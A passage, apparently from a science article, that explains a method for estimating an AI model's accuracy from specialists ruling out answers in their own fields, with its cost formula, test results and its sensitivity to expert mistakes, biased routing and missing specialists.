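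Ruling out one answer provides less information than identifying the correct one, so a developer needs more judgements to get an equally precise estimate. With K possible answers and a model that is right a fraction A of the time, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2) / A times as many, which is 4.75 times in this example. If a full diagnosis takes 30 minutes of expert time and a specialist can rule out her own field in 2, the method takes 9.5 minutes for each full diagnosis it replaces, saving about two-thirds of the time. If ruling out a field takes 10 minutes, the method takes 47.5 minutes, longer than the full diagnosis. With 16 possible answers and a model that is right only 20% of the time, a developer would need 71 times as many judgements.

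Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing exams and on sets of financial reports and medical abstracts. Estimates that combined ruled-out answers with some correct ones were usually close to the model's score on the full test. On one set of medical exam questions, the combined estimate was 91.9% and the full score was 92.7%. They also used the partial judgements to choose between ways of organising several AI models into a team, and these teams did better than ones people had designed.

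No specialists took part, however. The researchers produced the partial judgements from the tests' answer keys, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how quickly or accurately real experts would work. The formula multiplies the effect of experts' mistakes by K − 1. With five diagnoses, if specialists wrongly ruled out the correct one in 5% of the cases that belong to their own field, a model that is 80% accurate would appear to be about 76% accurate.

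Choosing the specialist at random matters even more. A hospital would naturally send a case that looks like heart disease to a cardiologist. If she rules out heart disease, she eliminates the most plausible wrong answer, which the model is also more likely to have chosen. If an 80% accurate model chose that answer in 60% of its errors, instead of the 25% that the formula assumes, r would be 12% and the formula would estimate the model's accuracy at 52%.

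The method is most useful for difficult questions that cross several fields. It adds nothing for the apixaban question, which one physician can answer in a few minutes. The method may also help with shared errors, because specialists from different fields are less likely to have learnt the same false rule than people who trained together. But a cardiologist may still accept a wrong answer from the model if it matches her own mistaken belief about heart disease.

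The developer also needs a specialist for every possible answer. If it can't find a kidney specialist and divides the questions among the other four, nobody will rule out kidney disease. A model that tends to diagnose it wrongly will then look more accurate than it is.
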